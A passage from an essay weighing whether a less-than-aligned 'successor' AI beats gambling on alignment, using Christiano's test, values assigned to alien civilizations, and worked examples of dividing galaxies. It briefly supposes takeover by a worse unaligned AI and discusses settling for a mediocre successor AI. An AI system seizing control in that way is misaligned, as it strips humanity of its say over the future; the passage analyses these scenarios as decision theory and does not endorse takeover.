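To pass Christiano's test of a good successor, an AI has to be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, its r has to be above 0.9. But if aliens would claim some of the resources after our extinction, the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1sa, so the threshold is higher the better aliens would do in our place. On Mei's figures, 0.1sa is 0.042, so r has to be above 0.942.

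Extinction has little effect on the result because it has only a 10% chance of happening. Christiano discussed good successors as a plan for a world in which alignment proves difficult, and in such a world the odds could be much worse. The table gives the r an AI would need in order to be better than the gamble:

| Chance of aligned AI, with extinction otherwise | Extinction worth 0 | Extinction worth 0.42 | Extinction worth 0.84 |
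|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.942 | 0.984 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

If nobody else will ever use the stars and we have only a 10% chance of building aligned AI, even an AI worth 0.2 times as much as an aligned one would be better than gambling on alignment. But if aliens would use the stars well, that AI would achieve far less than they would. So people who want to build a mediocre successor as a last resort are assuming that space would otherwise stay empty.

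The gamble's bad outcome might also be takeover by a worse AI. If that AI had an r of 0.25, a gamble with a 90% chance of success would be worth 0.925, so the successor would need an r above 0.925 to be the better choice.

Christiano was mostly asking what the AI would do with the rest of the universe, not what would happen on Earth. An AI that could be trusted to keep a promise to leave Earth alone would have a large advantage over a gamble that might kill everyone. This would matter especially to Ana, who wants humanity to have one secure galaxy and is impartial about the rest. She would probably accept a lower r from an AI that left humans the Milky Way. Even an AI that passed the test would leave us with fewer options than an aligned one.

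### Meeting aliens

Humans and aliens might both survive and eventually meet, though Soares expects this to happen a very long time from now. He thinks aliens who wanted resources would spread at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Any who evolved a billion years before us are probably more than a billion light years away, since otherwise they would have taken Earth already. He estimates from how early humans appeared in the universe's history that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away. By the time they met, each civilization would probably control an enormous region.

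One commenter on Tabarrok's essay suggested that strict utilitarians should be happy to search for aliens, because even if the search led hostile aliens to Earth and they killed us, the universe would at least contain a thriving civilization. Another replied that a thriving civilization might still think it acceptable to torture its children, and that any signal we received could have come from an unaligned AI. Even a strict utilitarian who set *a* at 1 would have to count the deaths of everyone on Earth.

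Soares suspects that it would be good for humans to meet aliens, even though humans would then control less of the universe. He thinks much of the value of alien civilizations might come from their dealings with humans and from their having a fair share of the stars. But he wouldn't want humans to give the aliens extra stars. If humans controlled three times as much, he says, they probably shouldn't hand over a third of it to make the shares equal.

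Soares's two views are consistent. Suppose humans would have four regions if they were alone, or three if aliens had the fourth, and that a region held by aliens is worth half as much as one held by humans (a = 0.5). Being alone is then worth 4, and sharing the universe is worth 3.5 before counting the meeting itself. If friendship, trade and fairness add 1, the total is 4.5, which is better than being alone. But if humans then gave away one of their three regions, the total would fall to 4, unless the equal division added at least 0.5. Soares thinks fairness matters a great deal to people, but not usually that much.

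Someone who holds the impartial view wants each unclaimed galaxy to go to whoever would do the most good there, and has no reason to want equal shares for their own sake. If aliens would do twice as much good as humans, that could mean giving aliens every unclaimed galaxy. But impartial people who respect rights wouldn't drive humans or aliens out of a galaxy where they already lived, regardless of what Baum's self-sacrificing civilizations might do.

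Ana and Carla are both loyal to the human species. Ana would share generously with aliens once humanity was safe, while Carla would give up a galaxy only if the aliens would do more than ten times as much good with it as humans would. People who care about humanity's descendants may choose differently depending on how those descendants turn out. Elsa, for example, adds a bonus of 50 for descent. If the descendants had become basalt stackers and the aliens shared her values, she would value the descendants' control of a galaxy at 60, including the bonus, and the aliens' control at 100, so she would want the aliens to have it.

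People who judge by their reflective values may want very different things from the same meeting with aliens. Farah, who would care only about pleasure and pain, would want each galaxy to go to whichever civilization would produce the most happiness there. Someone who valued variety might ask what the aliens neglect, as the writer Jim Buhler suggested in 2023. If the aliens were already filling their region with calm contentment, she might want humans to concentrate on music, discovery and jokes, and see less reason to argue about the border between the two regions.

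Any of these people could still prefer an even division to a war. Tomasik worries that competition between several civilizations could be dangerous, while Soares expects them to trade because both would have the best technology possible and fighting would waste resources. Suppose the two sides dispute 100 galaxies, and a war would ruin 30 of them. If humans were certain to win, they would get 70 usable galaxies, with a value of 70. An even split would give each side 50 galaxies, and if a is 0.5, its total value would be 50 + 25 = 75. Mei should therefore accept the split even though she thinks humans would use every galaxy twice as well. Karl, who sees no value in alien control, would prefer a war that humans were certain to win. If humans had only an even chance of winning, he would expect 35 from the war and 50 from the split, so he should accept the split too.
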